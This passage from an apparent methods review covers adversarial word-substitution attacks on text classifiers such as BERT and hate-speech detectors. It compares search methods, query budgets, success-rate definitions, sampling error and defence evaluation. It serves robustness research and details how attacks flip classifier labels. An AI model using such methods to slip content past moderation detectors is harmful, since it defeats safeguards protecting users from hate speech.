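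- substitutes from WordNet, with a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9 on the angular scale, or a cosine of about 0.951.

They attacked BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 MR reviews and 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. That makes fifteen combinations of model, dataset and search space. There was no limit on queries beyond each method's own stopping rule. These are the success rates for BERT in percent, with "CF" for the counter-fitted embeddings:

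| Search method | Yelp, CF | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | MR, CF | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet | SNLI, CF | SNLI, HowNet | SNLI, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 39.5 | 93.2 | 63.2 | 20.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 19.8 | 87.3 | 49.6 |
| Beam, b = 4 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 65.9 | 21.4 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 20.1 | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 42.7 | 95.6 | 67.3 | 21.8 | 81.2 | 65.8 | 20.1 | 89.4 | 52.6 |
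| Unknown token | 33.2 | 92.3 | 55.3 | 17.8 | 53.6 | 55.6 | 19.3 | 85.1 | 47.3 |
| Deletion | 33.7 | 91.9 | 54.3 | 17.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 18.5 | 84.8 | 46.7 |
| PWWS | 35.3 | 95.1 | 58.2 | 21.0 | 73.6 | 58.2 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 49.1 |
| Gradient | 33.2 | 77.6 | 53.7 | 19.8 | 56.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 68.4 | 46.9 |
| Random order | 29.9 | 72.3 | 53.9 | 17.6 | 48.8 | 53.4 | 18.3 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Genetic | 37.6 | 89.3 | 62.1 | 21.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 20.0 | 89.0 | 52.2 |
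| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 96.6 | 74.9 | 21.8 | 82.4 | 65.4 | 20.1 | 89.1 | 51.9 |

The LSTM was easier to fool:

| Search method | Yelp, CF | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | MR, CF | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 53.0 | 98.2 | 80.0 | 38.4 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Beam, b = 4 | 53.2 | 98.5 | 81.7 | 38.6 | 88.6 | 75.6 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 53.5 | 98.6 | 82.3 | 38.6 | 88.8 | 76.0 |
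| Unknown token | 49.3 | 95.2 | 75.8 | 35.8 | 81.0 | 72.0 |
| Deletion | 49.1 | 95.2 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 80.2 | 72.0 |
| PWWS | 51.2 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 37.6 | 86.2 | 73.4 |
| Gradient | 49.3 | 90.0 | 75.3 | 35.4 | 76.6 | 72.8 |
| Random order | 47.4 | 88.3 | 74.6 | 34.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| Genetic | 51.3 | 98.3 | 78.5 | 39.0 | 88.6 | 76.0 |
| Particle swarm | 54.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 39.0 | 89.0 | 76.6 |

For BERT on Yelp with counter-fitted embeddings, the success rate ranges from 29.9% to 47.2% depending on the search method, a difference of 17 points. With unknown-token ranking held fixed, it ranges from 33.2% to 92.3% across the three search spaces, a difference of 59 points. The spaces differ in both their substitutes and their similarity checks, so the benchmark does not show how much each contributes to the 59 points.

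The search method can matter nearly as much as the search space. On MR with HowNet, attack success rates against BERT range from 48.8% to 82.4% across search methods, a difference of 34 points, while the success rate of unknown-token ranking varies by 38 points across the three search spaces. The search method can also change which space gives the higher success rate. On MR, unknown-token ranking succeeds slightly more often with WordNet (55.6%) than with HowNet (53.6%), but particle swarm succeeds more often with HowNet (82.4%) than with WordNet (65.4%).

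The next table gives the average number of queries for BERT in two of the spaces.

| Search method | Yelp, CF | Yelp, HowNet | MR, CF | MR, HowNet | SNLI, CF | SNLI, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 810 | 3,668 | 35 | 214 | 7 | 77 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 5,546 | 19,810 | 175 | 632 | 18 | 125 |
| Unknown token | 187 | 344 | 28 | 58 | 22 | 47 |
| PWWS | 259 | 1,300 | 41 | 205 | 26 | 116 |
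| Random order | 61 | 279 | 12 | 49 | 5 | 30 |
| Genetic | 5,098 | 11,015 | 516 | 1,670 | 78 | 477 |
| Particle swarm | 20,279 | 62,346 | 2,413 | 2,039 | 1,248 | 398 |

On MR with HowNet, unknown-token ranking succeeds on 53.6% of reviews and averages 58 queries. A random order averages 49 queries, and its success rate is only 4.8 points lower. PWWS reaches 73.6% but averages 205 queries. Full greedy search reaches 78.6% with just nine more queries than PWWS.

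One likely reason the order matters, even when the attack can visit every word, is that the BERTScore limit covers the whole text. A search that starts with unhelpful words uses up some of the permitted dissimilarity and may then be unable to change the words that would flip the label. HowNet's substitutes have no word-level threshold to pass, so a single one can use up a lot of the permitted dissimilarity. This would also explain why the order makes little difference with counter-fitted embeddings, where each substitute has to be very close to the original word.

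Yoo and colleagues question whether PWWS is worth using. It made more queries than full greedy search in eight of the fifteen settings, and full greedy search succeeded 2.5% more often on average. That figure appears to be relative, since the average difference in the tables is about 1.5 percentage points. They also criticize the genetic algorithm, which used more queries than beam search with b = 8 in eleven settings and had a higher success rate in only one.

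Particle swarm beat the same beam search by 1.2 points on average but used 6.3 times as many queries, or 10.8 times as many including an outlier on SNLI. About three-quarters of its advantage comes from BERT on Yelp, so there is little reason to use it on short texts. Small gaps on such texts mean little, since 0.2 points on MR is a single review.

Beam search also changed the fewest words. On Yelp texts that every method attacked successfully with counter-fitted embeddings, beam search with b = 8 changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.5% for unknown-token ranking. Attacks that change fewer words generally keep the text closer to the original, as measured by the sentence encoder.

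### Why the best method depends on the budget

Success rates without a query limit favour methods that keep searching for a long time. Yoo and colleagues therefore also drew budget curves, which plot, for each budget B,

R(B) = share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds within B queries.

The curves run to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches rise early, but full greedy and beam search later overtake them. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lag behind.

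For example, suppose a text has 20 words with five substitutes each, and changing three words is enough to flip the label. If the ranking puts the right three words first, a ranked search needs 35 queries, 20 for the ranking and 15 for the substitutes. Full greedy search needs up to 5 × (20 + 19 + 18) = 285. For a text of 200 words, the ranked search needs 215 queries and full greedy search up to 2,985. Full greedy search catches up at larger budgets because it tests every available change in each round and so flips the labels of some texts on which the ranked search fails.

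At very small budgets, ranking the words takes too many queries. After 20 queries, the ranked search in the example has finished ranking but tried no substitutes, while a search in random order has tried all the substitutes for four words. The gradient and random orders therefore lead at the smallest budgets in the benchmark, but unknown-token and deletion ranking do better than random order at all larger ones.

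SNLI is an exception to the general pattern because its texts are short and, with counter-fitted embeddings, few substitutes pass the filters. Full greedy search averaged seven queries on SNLI, and unknown-token ranking averaged 22. Random order averaged five, so ranking probably accounts for most of the 22. When words have fewer than one allowed substitute on average, trying every substitute takes fewer queries than ranking the words.

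Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and greedy search with word importance ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. If the number of queries is no concern, they suggest beam search or particle swarm for long texts too. Any claim that one search method beats another should therefore be reported with the query budget and text length. A budget that is too small can also make a defence look strong.

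Drawing the curve of successful attacks against query budget B usually takes only one run. If a search makes the same choices whatever the budget, researchers can record how many queries each successful attack needed and count those that needed B or fewer.

### How query averages mislead

The query averages in the benchmark cover only successful attacks, which can make a weak attack look efficient. Suppose two attacks each target the same 100 texts:

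| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy texts | Succeeds after 20 queries each | Succeeds after 20 queries each |
| 30 harder texts | Fails after 200 queries each | Succeeds after 150 queries each |
| 20 hardest texts | Fails after 200 queries each | Fails after 200 queries each |
| Average over successes | 20 | 69 |
| Average over all texts | 110 | 95 |
| Total queries per success | 220 | 119 |

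B used fewer queries than A in total and fooled the model on 30 more texts. Its first average is still more than three times A's because it includes texts on which A's queries were not counted.

The same problem affects the comparison of PWWS with unknown-token ranking on MR. Their averages of 205 and 58 queries cover different sets of reviews, and PWWS succeeded on additional reviews that were probably harder. PWWS certainly needs more queries, but the ratio of 3.5 does not measure how many more it needs on the same review. When Yoo and colleagues measured the quality of the changed texts, they avoided this problem by using only inputs on which all methods had succeeded. Anyone with the individual results could compare query counts in the same way.

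Leaving out the ranking queries also distorts the count. Suppose an attack uses 200 queries to rank the words in a 200-word review and 30 to try substitutes. A program that counts only the second stage reports 30. A random-order attack that needs 60 then appears to use twice as many queries as the ranked attack, which actually used 230.

### Attacks that hardly search

Even the benchmark's random-order search picks the best substitute for each word. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) also removed this selection step. Their random baseline visits the words in random order, draws one substitute for each and keeps it if it moves the model towards a wrong label. A second baseline takes the farthest allowed neighbour, and a third takes the closest. A fourth, "continued sampling", repeatedly goes back over the text, drawing new substitutes until the label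 flips or it reaches a limit.

They tested these baselines against BERT under the benchmark's constraints for counter-fitted embeddings, then with both similarity thresholds lowered to 0.7, and finally with no constraints. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Method | MR, 0.9 | MR, 0.7 | MR, none | SNLI, 0.9 | SNLI, 0.7 | SNLI, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, b = 8 | 21.8 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 20.1 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
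| Unknown-token ranking | 17.8 | 78.2 | 99.6 | 19.6 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| Continued sampling | 17.3 | 63.9 | 98.7 | 18.7 | 84.5 | 99.9 |
| Farthest | 12.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 | 11.6 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| Random | 11.5 | 33.6 | 68.3 | 10.1 | 47.3 | 70.0 |
| Closest | 11.1 | 27.0 | 55.5 | 7.9 | 32.0 | 58.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, drawing one random substitute per word achieves about half of beam search's success rate on both datasets, and on MR it uses 5.4 queries instead of 175. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the lack of choice among substitutes. The 65,713 words in the counter-fitted embeddings have an average of 0.72 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Words with at least one such neighbour have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of the vocabulary has any. The other constraints reduce the choice further.

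They conclude that the constraints are too strict and the benchmark tasks too easy for meaningful research on search methods. Their results support this at the two extremes. Very strict constraints leave even a sophisticated search with almost no options to choose from, while almost any search succeeds without constraints if it runs long enough.

The results at 0.7, reported in the appendix, limit the conclusion. On MR, beam search leads continued sampling by 26.3 points at 0.7, 4.5 points at 0.9 and 1.3 points without constraints. Search methods therefore matter a good deal at intermediate thresholds, at least on film reviews. Continued sampling also owes part of its success to a looser rule, which lets it change the same word repeatedly. Without constraints, it changed 37.5% of the words in MR reviews, compared with 8.9% for beam search.

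The paper also partly reran the benchmark. For full greedy and beam search on MR, the success rates are identical to those of Yoo and colleagues. However, the success rate of PWWS dropped from 21.0% to 18.6%, although the method is deterministic. The genetic algorithm's success rate dropped from 21.8% to 19.4%, and its average query count rose from 516 to 2,658.6. The two studies probably did not average queries differently, since their counts for full greedy and beam search match. Berger and colleagues used a different scoring function but found that this did not change the results. The toolkit's code for PWWS and the genetic algorithm may have changed between the studies, but Berger and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

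### Later attacks under a fixed budget

Continued sampling does less well on long texts. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on IMDB in *BufferSearch*, where it lowered BERT's accuracy only from 90.9% to 62.8%, with an average of 125 queries. Their own attack lowered accuracy to 11.7% but used about 502 queries, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better at an equal number of queries.

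BufferSearch ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, but saves queries when choosing substitutes. It keeps a table of how much each substitution lowered the correct label's score in earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, it uses a statistical test to pick the substitutes with the strongest record and skips the rest. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, it used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler. Against BERT on MR, it used 86 queries compared with TextFooler's 145, and left the model with an accuracy of 10.5% rather than 9.5%.

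Lv and colleagues then stopped every attack at a fixed number of queries, from 30 to 750 on MR and from 100 to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp. BufferSearch found several times as many adversarial examples as TextFooler and PWWS at low budgets, and the three converged as the budget rose. As in the earlier curves, a method's advantage depends on where the attack is stopped. At 100 queries on IMDB, however, none of these attacks can finish ranking the words in a review of average length (215 words), so results at the lowest budgets there mainly reflect shorter reviews.

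BufferSearch also makes a per-text query budget harder to interpret, because its attack on the 500th review benefits from queries made on the previous 499, while TextFooler starts over with each text. This saves queries for an attacker with many texts to get past the same model, but not for one with a single text. A fair comparison would report the total number of queries for the whole sequence and the number of texts in it.

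Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, instead learn the importance of words during the attack. Their method fits a statistical model to the texts it has already tried and uses it to choose which combination to try next. Each position i has a parameter β(i). A difference between two texts at that position multiplies their predicted similarity by exp(−1/β(i)), so a small β(i) means the word there strongly affects the victim model. The method updates these parameters as new results come in, whereas TextFooler never revises its ranking.

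The method divides long texts into blocks and first ranks the blocks by deleting each in turn. With blocks of 40 words, ranking a 200-word review would take five queries, instead of the 200 needed to delete each word separately. After a success, the method uses more queries to reduce the number of changed words. Lee and colleagues report higher success rates with fewer queries than earlier attacks in all their experiments. Anyone repeating the comparison has to decide whether to stop counting queries at the first success or include those used to reduce the number of changed words.

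### What a failed search proves

Lee and colleagues also compare how many texts different methods can consider. If C(i) is the number of choices for word i, including the original, and the text has l words, a ranked greedy search considers at most

C(1) + C(2) + … + C(l) − l + 1

texts, while the full space contains C(1) × C(2) × … × C(l). They call the first number the size of the greedy method's search space. It is more precisely the number of texts that one run can try, because a different victim model could lead the same search to other combinations. For the film review, with 51 choices at each of the eight open positions, the search tries at most 401 of about 46 trillion texts.

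One label-flipping text in the search space proves that the model is vulnerable there, but a failed search shows only that none of the texts it tried flipped the label. In the benchmark's results for MR with HowNet, unknown-token ranking failed on 46.4% of the reviews. Particle swarm succeeded on 82.4%, so the ranked search missed a label-flipping text for at least 28.8% of all reviews, or 62% of its failures.

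Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, examine this asymmetry mathematically. Their attacker may use any paraphrase within a distance η of the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. They give a covering condition under which a failed search supports a conclusion about untried paraphrases. If every change up to the distance η − δ lies within δ of a tried text, a failed search rules out label flips up to the distance η − 2δ. When δ is one tenth of η, the guarantee extends to 80% of η.

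The guarantee holds only for a local, linear approximation of the two models. The condition is very hard to meet because the number of texts needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which a paraphrase can vary. With ten directions and a gap of one tenth, the number is on the order of ten billion.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also tested the effect of searching more widely, using FinBERT, a classifier for the sentiment of financial news, and 185 sentences with up to 40 generated paraphrases each. With four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence, the search found a label flip for at most about 11% of the sentences. This rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases and 39% with all of them, so someone who stopped at four would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness. Their linear model predicts flips for about 97% of the sentences, but they note that it overstates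 the number of real flips.

They also give a bound for an attack that fails on all n randomly chosen inputs. With 95% confidence, its true success rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3% for 100 inputs. The bound applies only to that attack with those settings, and a more thorough search could still succeed often.

One advantage of word substitution over free paraphrasing is its finite search space. If only a few words in a sentence have allowed substitutes, an attack can try every changed text. If the attack then fails, no text in that space flips the label. This may be nearly the case on MR and SNLI with a word threshold of 0.9, where beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm have almost the same success rates. On Yelp, particle swarm's success rate is still 4.5 points higher than that of the widest beam search in the same space, so failures there by methods that use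 fewer queries are much weaker evidence of the model's robustness.

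## Success metrics, test samples and victim models

After an attack has run on every input in a sample, the researcher still has to turn the outcomes into a percentage. Suppose that the sample has N inputs, that the victim model classifies C of them correctly before the attack, and that the attack flips K of those. Then

clean accuracy = C/N,

attack success rate = K/C,

accuracy under attack = (C − K)/N.

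Any two of these determine the other:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack)/(clean accuracy).

Take 1,000 inputs, of which the model classifies 900 correctly, and an attack that flips 720 of the 900.

| What the percentage covers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips among inputs that were correct before the attack | 720/900 | 80% |
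| Flips among all inputs | 720/1,000 | 72% |
| All errors after the attack, including the 100 that existed before | 820/1,000 | 82% |
| Accuracy under attack | 180/1,000 | 18% |

A paper could call any of the first three a success rate. The lowest and highest differ by 10 points, which is the model's error rate before the attack. The choice hardly matters for a classifier with 99% accuracy but matters a lot for one with 80%.

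### What papers divide by

Alzantot and colleagues explain that they attacked only correctly classified inputs "to limit the accuracy levels of the victim models from confounding our results". Their 97% therefore corresponds to the 80% in the example.

Jin and colleagues instead judge an attack mainly by how far it lowers accuracy, which corresponds to the 72%. This drop can never exceed the clean accuracy, so it makes weak classifiers look more robust. On the MR film reviews, TextFooler lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8% and BERT's from 86.0% to 11.5%. The drops are nearly equal, at 75.2 and 74.5 points, but the success rates are 96.4% and 86.6%.

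Some definitions are ambiguous. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) divides the successes by "the number of all texts attempted", without saying whether the attack attempts inputs that the model already gets wrong. The paper's figures show that it does not. For TextFooler against BERT on AG News, Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.5%, an accuracy under attack of 19.1% and a success rate of 79.6%. Dividing by the correctly classified inputs gives 79.8%, while the other two definitions would give 75.4% and 80.9%. The remaining difference of 0.2 points probably comes from the samples, because they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and the other two figures on 1,000 inputs from it.

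The same conversion can reveal misprints. In another of their tables, one model's accuracy under attack is 45.2% and the attack's success rate is 55.3%. These figures imply a clean accuracy of 45.2%/(1 − 0.553), or 101%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reran attacks on hate-speech detectors from an earlier benchmark, HateBench. It defines the success rate as the share of altered texts "misclassified as non-hate". Taken literally, this includes texts that the detector had missed before any change, like the 82% in the example. But one published rate, 72.8%, can't be a share of all 120 inputs, because 87 successes give 72.5% and 88 give 73.3%. It does fit 83 of 114, so the researchers probably left out the six inputs that had counted as non-hate from the start.

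When an attack produces several texts per input, researchers must also choose whether to measure success per input, where one successful text is enough, or per text. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some rates each way. It tested decision models, which take an instruction and a set of options and return a choice or a score. If an attack makes four versions of each of ten inputs, and exactly one version succeeds for six inputs and none succeeds for the other four, the success rate is 60% per input and 6/40 = 15% per text. The rate per input cannot fall as an attack tries more versions, so papers need to report the number of tries alongside it.

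### A low success rate and a poor model

Success rate and accuracy under attack can also rank victim models differently. Of the models that Lan and colleagues tested on 141 altered texts, GLiNER2.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 11.4%, but it answered only 49.6% of the original texts correctly and 46.8% of the altered ones. The attacks broke a larger share of the correct answers from OpenAI's decision model, but it was still far more accurate, with 91.4% on the original texts and 77.9% on the altered ones. Accuracy under attack is therefore more useful for choosing a model to deploy, and success rate for studying how easily correct decisions break.

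The conversion formula also fails for GLiNER2.5. The model was right on 70 of the original texts, and the attacks flipped eight of them, which should leave 62 correct answers, or 44.0%. The reported 46.8% corresponds to 66 correct answers, so the attacks must also have turned four wrong answers into correct ones. The formula holds only if the experiment leaves misclassified inputs unchanged and counts them as errors.

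### How much a random sample can mislead

A different random sample of test inputs would give a somewhat different success rate. For a share p measured on n attacked inputs, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a success rate of 85%, the 95% margin of error is 6.4 percentage points with 120 inputs and 2.2 points with 1,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs. These counts include only inputs that the attack tried, so a sample of 1,000 reviews provides 860 if the model misclassifies 140 of them before the attack.

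The formula works badly for success rates near 0% and 100%. For 117 successes in 120 attempts, it gives an upper limit of 100.3%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 92.9% to 99.1%.

Two attacks on the same inputs allow a more precise comparison, because some texts are easy for both and others hard for both. Let b be the number of inputs on which only the first attack succeeds, and c the number on which only the second does. The difference between the success rates is (b − c)/n, with a margin of about

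1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Suppose two attacks succeed on 85% and 82% of the same 1,000 inputs, with 40 inputs where only the first succeeds and 10 where only the second does. The difference is 3 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.4 points. If each attack had run on its own sample of 1,000 inputs, the margin would be 3.3 points and the difference could be due to chance.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling the inputs. They don't account for errors in how the researchers prepared the texts, and they don't apply to other victim models.

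### Text length, truncation and splits

Alzantot and colleagues give the average length of an IMDB review as 229 words but limited reviews to 100 words in their experiments. The reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked averaged 215 words. Shortening a review reduces the number of words that an attack can change, so under a 20% cap it may change 45 words in a 229-word review but only 20 in a 100-word one. Shortening a review may also remove the sentence that states the reviewer's verdict, which would change the clean accuracy.

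The victim model may also truncate its input while the attack still works on the full text. Suppose a model processes only the first 400 words of an 885-word article. An attack that ranks words by deleting each one in turn uses 485 queries on words the model never processes. If the attack then changes ten words, the paper can report changing 1.1% of the article or 2.5% of the words the model processed.

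Li and colleagues found BERT easier to attack on IMDB than on AG News and think this is probably because IMDB texts are longer. TextFooler succeeded on 88.8% of IMDB inputs and 79.6% of AG News inputs. Attacks could change up to 10% of the words on IMDB and 30% on AG News, which is about 20 words in a review of average length and 13 in an average news item. The datasets also differ in subject matter and number of labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

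A mismatch in clean accuracy can reveal an unreported difference between how a model was tested and how it was attacked. Jin and colleagues report that their LSTM correctly classified 99.9% of a fake-news test set but only 94.0% of the 1,000 inputs they attacked. The test set has about 2,000 articles, so the model made about two errors on the full set but 60 on the attacked inputs. Randomly sampling the test set cannot produce so many errors. The model, the articles or the preprocessing must have differed between the two measurements, and the paper does not explain the difference.

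The split between training and test data causes a related problem. For MR, Jin and colleagues used 90% of the reviews for training and 10% for testing. Someone who downloads their trained model and draws a new random 10% would get a test set with about 90% of its reviews from the model's training data. Models usually do better on texts they were trained on. When Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial examples to the training data, the retrained model classified almost all of those examples correctly but was no more robust on the test set. Rerunning the experiment therefore requires the original list of test inputs as well as the name of the dataset.

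### What a fresh sample did to HateBench

Becker and colleagues measured how much a result can depend on the sample. They attacked the detectors TweetHate, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation, which each give a text a score between 0 and 1. An attack succeeds if the score falls below a threshold. They reran the attacks first on the 120 texts from the original experiment, then on 120 texts newly drawn from the same dataset. The table gives the success rates in percent for the two detectors they could compare directly with the original study.

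| Attack | Perspective: published | Rerun | New sample | TweetHate: published | Rerun | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.6 | 96.6 | 88.3 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| PWWS | 93.3 | 93.3 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| TextFooler, identity words protected | 85.2 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 92.8 |
| TextBugger | 84.9 | 86.6 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 69.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 82.4 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 79.8 |
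| DeepWordBug | 78.2 | 77.3 | 71.7 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 66.7 |

On the original texts, eight of the twelve rates came within one point of the published figure. The largest difference was 5 points, for the attack that has a language model paraphrase the text. On the new texts, the rates were on average 6.2 points lower than in the rerun.

The order of the attacks changed much less. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was 0.92. TextFooler came first and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, came last on both detectors and in both samples. The middle ranks were less stable. On Perspective, paraphrasing moved from fifth place in the published results to third on the new sample.

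Becker and colleagues suspect that the original sample was too easy. The original researchers selected texts that all three detectors flagged, but for Moderation they used a threshold of 0.055 to select texts and 0.37 to score attacks. An unmodified text with a score of 0.20 would therefore count as hate speech during selection and as non-hate during scoring. Six of the 120 texts fell between the two thresholds.

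The mismatch is a fault, but it explains the drop poorly. Perspective and TweetHate had the same threshold at both stages, yet their rates fell by 7.8 and 4.6 points on average. The newer Moderation model's rates fell by only 1.9 points. Replacing six of the 120 texts can lower a rate by at most 5 points, and only if all six originals flipped and none of their replacements did.

The samples also differed in their share of texts from jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a language model's safety training. These texts made up 83% of the original sample but 95% of the pool it should have come from. Chance is also a plausible cause. For two separate samples of 120 with success rates near 85%, the margin of error for the difference is about 9 points. Becker and colleagues report a significance test with p = 0.0012, but the test treats the twelve differences as independent. All the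 attacks ran on the same texts, so a sample that happened to be easy would raise most of the rates together.

They also attacked 120 texts written by a partly different set of language models. The rates differed from the published ones by an average of 4.7 points on Perspective and 3.8 on TweetHate, in no consistent direction.

### The victim model and its version

With the same attack and dataset, switching to a different type of classifier can change the result more than switching to a new sample did in HateBench. On IMDB, the success rates calculated from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues report are 100% for a convolutional network, 99.7% for an LSTM and 85.0% for BERT.

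Two copies of the same type of classifier can differ too, because training usually starts from random values and presents the examples in random order. Attacking 1,000 inputs gives a precise estimate for one trained copy, or checkpoint, but doesn't show how the attack would do on another. A claim about BERT in general therefore requires testing several checkpoints and reporting the spread of results. To show that one attack beats another, both must be run on the same checkpoint.

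The original checkpoint of a commercial model may no longer be available. OpenAI had retired the version of Moderation used in the original HateBench study, so Becker and colleagues attacked its successor with the same 120 texts. The success rates differed by about 5 percentage points on average. The success rate of the TextFooler variant that does not change identity words dropped from 95.5% to 82.5%, which moved it from second to fourth among the six attacks.

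Most of the rates fell, and Becker and colleagues conclude that the newer model is slightly more robust. However, they kept the old model's threshold of 0.37. If the new model gives all texts higher scores, attacks have to lower the scores further to succeed, even though the model is no better at recognising hate speech. It would also flag more harmless texts. A comparison of two detectors could avoid this by choosing thresholds that give both the same false-alarm rate.

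Success rates also depend on which victim model the attack queried during its search. Lan and colleagues built their altered texts by attacking one model, Jev, and then gave the same texts to five others. Charmer, an attack that edits single characters, succeeded on 93.1% of inputs with Jev but on only 12.9% to 28.2% with the others. (These rates cover only inputs for which Charmer's text had passed a check of its label.) The other five models may be less robust to Charmer than the low rates suggest, because the attack never searched for their weaknesses. Testing their robustness would require running the attack on each of them.

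### Random flips and changed labels

Some models give different answers to the same request, so an attack may get credit for an error that would have happened anyway. To measure this, Lan and colleagues sent Jev each unchanged input eight more times and recorded how often at least one answer was wrong. They also reported two success rates for each attack with the same denominator, one counting all flips and the other counting only flips where the text kept its label. A flip counted toward the second rate only if two other language models answered the altered task correctly without seeing the reference answer.

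| Task | Correct inputs | Wrong in eight reruns | TextFooler, all flips | TextFooler, label kept | DeepWordBug, all flips | DeepWordBug, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 98 | 0.0% | 30.6% | 12.2% | 22.4% | 18.4% |
| Knowledge questions | 204 | 1.0% | 83.8% | 6.9% | 52.9% | 11.8% |
| Robot-arm judgements | 78 | 0.0% | 80.8% | 3.8% | 48.7% | 33.3% |
| Security incidents | 30 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% |
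| Driving decisions | 93 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

In the driving task, TextFooler flipped three of 93 decisions, and repeating the unchanged requests also produced errors on three. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that TextFooler had any effect. It also doesn't prove that the three flips were random, because the reruns had eight chances to produce an error and the attack's final text usually had one.

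Eight reruns may still be too few to show how much a search benefits from chance. If a model answers an input wrongly 1% of the time, eight reruns have a 7.7% chance of including an error. TextFooler averaged 329 queries per input on Jev in four of the datasets. If each query had the same 1% chance of a random error, at least one error would occur 96% of the time, and an attack that stops at the first wrong answer would report it as a success. Sending the final text to the model several more times would show whether the wrong answer persists.

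TextFooler flips more answers than DeepWordBug in the first three tasks, but DeepWordBug has more successes that keep the label. On the robot-arm task, the label check reduces TextFooler's successes from 63 to 3 and DeepWordBug's from 38 to 26.

The checked rate is also flawed, because the judging models can fail on a task even when the attack has not damaged it. *DecisionRobust*, for example, includes a task to predict the direction of market prices, where even a good judge may miss the reference answer. Running the judges on the unchanged inputs would show how often this happens. Without those results, a large drop from the raw rate to the checked rate could come from either bad adversarial texts or a hard task.

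### When the order of attacks is more reliable than the percentages

For one victim model and one sample, the number of inputs N and the number the model classifies correctly C are fixed. The three versions of the success rate, K/C, K/N and (N − C + K)/N, all rise with the number of flips K, so choosing between them changes the percentages but not the order of the attacks. An unusually easy sample helps every attack, so it too often changes the percentages more than the order. This is why HateBench's ranking mostly held on a fresh sample although its percentages did not. The order is still reliable only when the gaps between attacks are larger than the paired margin, and it is uninformative when nearly every attack succeeds.

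A ranking of victim models depends more on the choice of measure, because C differs from model to model. On MR, the convolutional network and BERT looked equally vulnerable by one measure but differed by 10 points on another.

An error that affects some attacks or models more than others makes both the ranking and the percentages unreliable. This can happen if one attack changes the correct label more often, gets more tries on an unstable model, or runs on a different sample or checkpoint. Among the six models in the first round of *DecisionRobust*, Bosun had the lowest raw success rate, at 38.9%, compared with 48.8% for AutoTrust. After the label check, AutoTrust had the lowest rate, at 12.5%, and Bosun had the second highest, at 22.5%.

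## Testing defences under the same attack settings

A defence is any change to a classifier or its training that is meant to make attacks fail more often. To test one, researchers attack two victim models, one with the defence and one without, and compare the results. The measured gain depends on the attack as well as the defence. Suppose an attack needs 100 queries per text to fool the ordinary model and 400 to fool the defended one. The defence seems to stop every attack if the limit is 200 queries per text, but it stops none if the limit is 500.

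A narrow synonym list can have the same effect, because an attack can't exploit a weakness if none of its substitutes trigger it. A defence against misspellings will also look strong in a paper that tests only misspellings. The choice of metric can mislead too. A classifier that labels every film review "negative" has an attack success rate of 0%, since no rewording changes its answer. If half of the test reviews are negative, its accuracy under attack is 50%, higher than that of any defence on IMDB in the benchmark described next. Readers need to see its clean accuracy, also 50%, to tell that it does no better than chance.

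### One protocol for eleven defences

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues tested eleven defences for BERT under common settings. Earlier defence papers had used attacks with different synonym sources, query budgets and limits on changed words, and most had tried very few attacks. The benchmark runs TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack against every defence, within these limits:

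| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | At most 30% | At most 10% |
| Sentence-encoder similarity | At least 0.84 | At least 0.84 |
| Synonyms per word | At most 50 | At most 50 |
| Queries | 50 × number of words | 50 × number of words |
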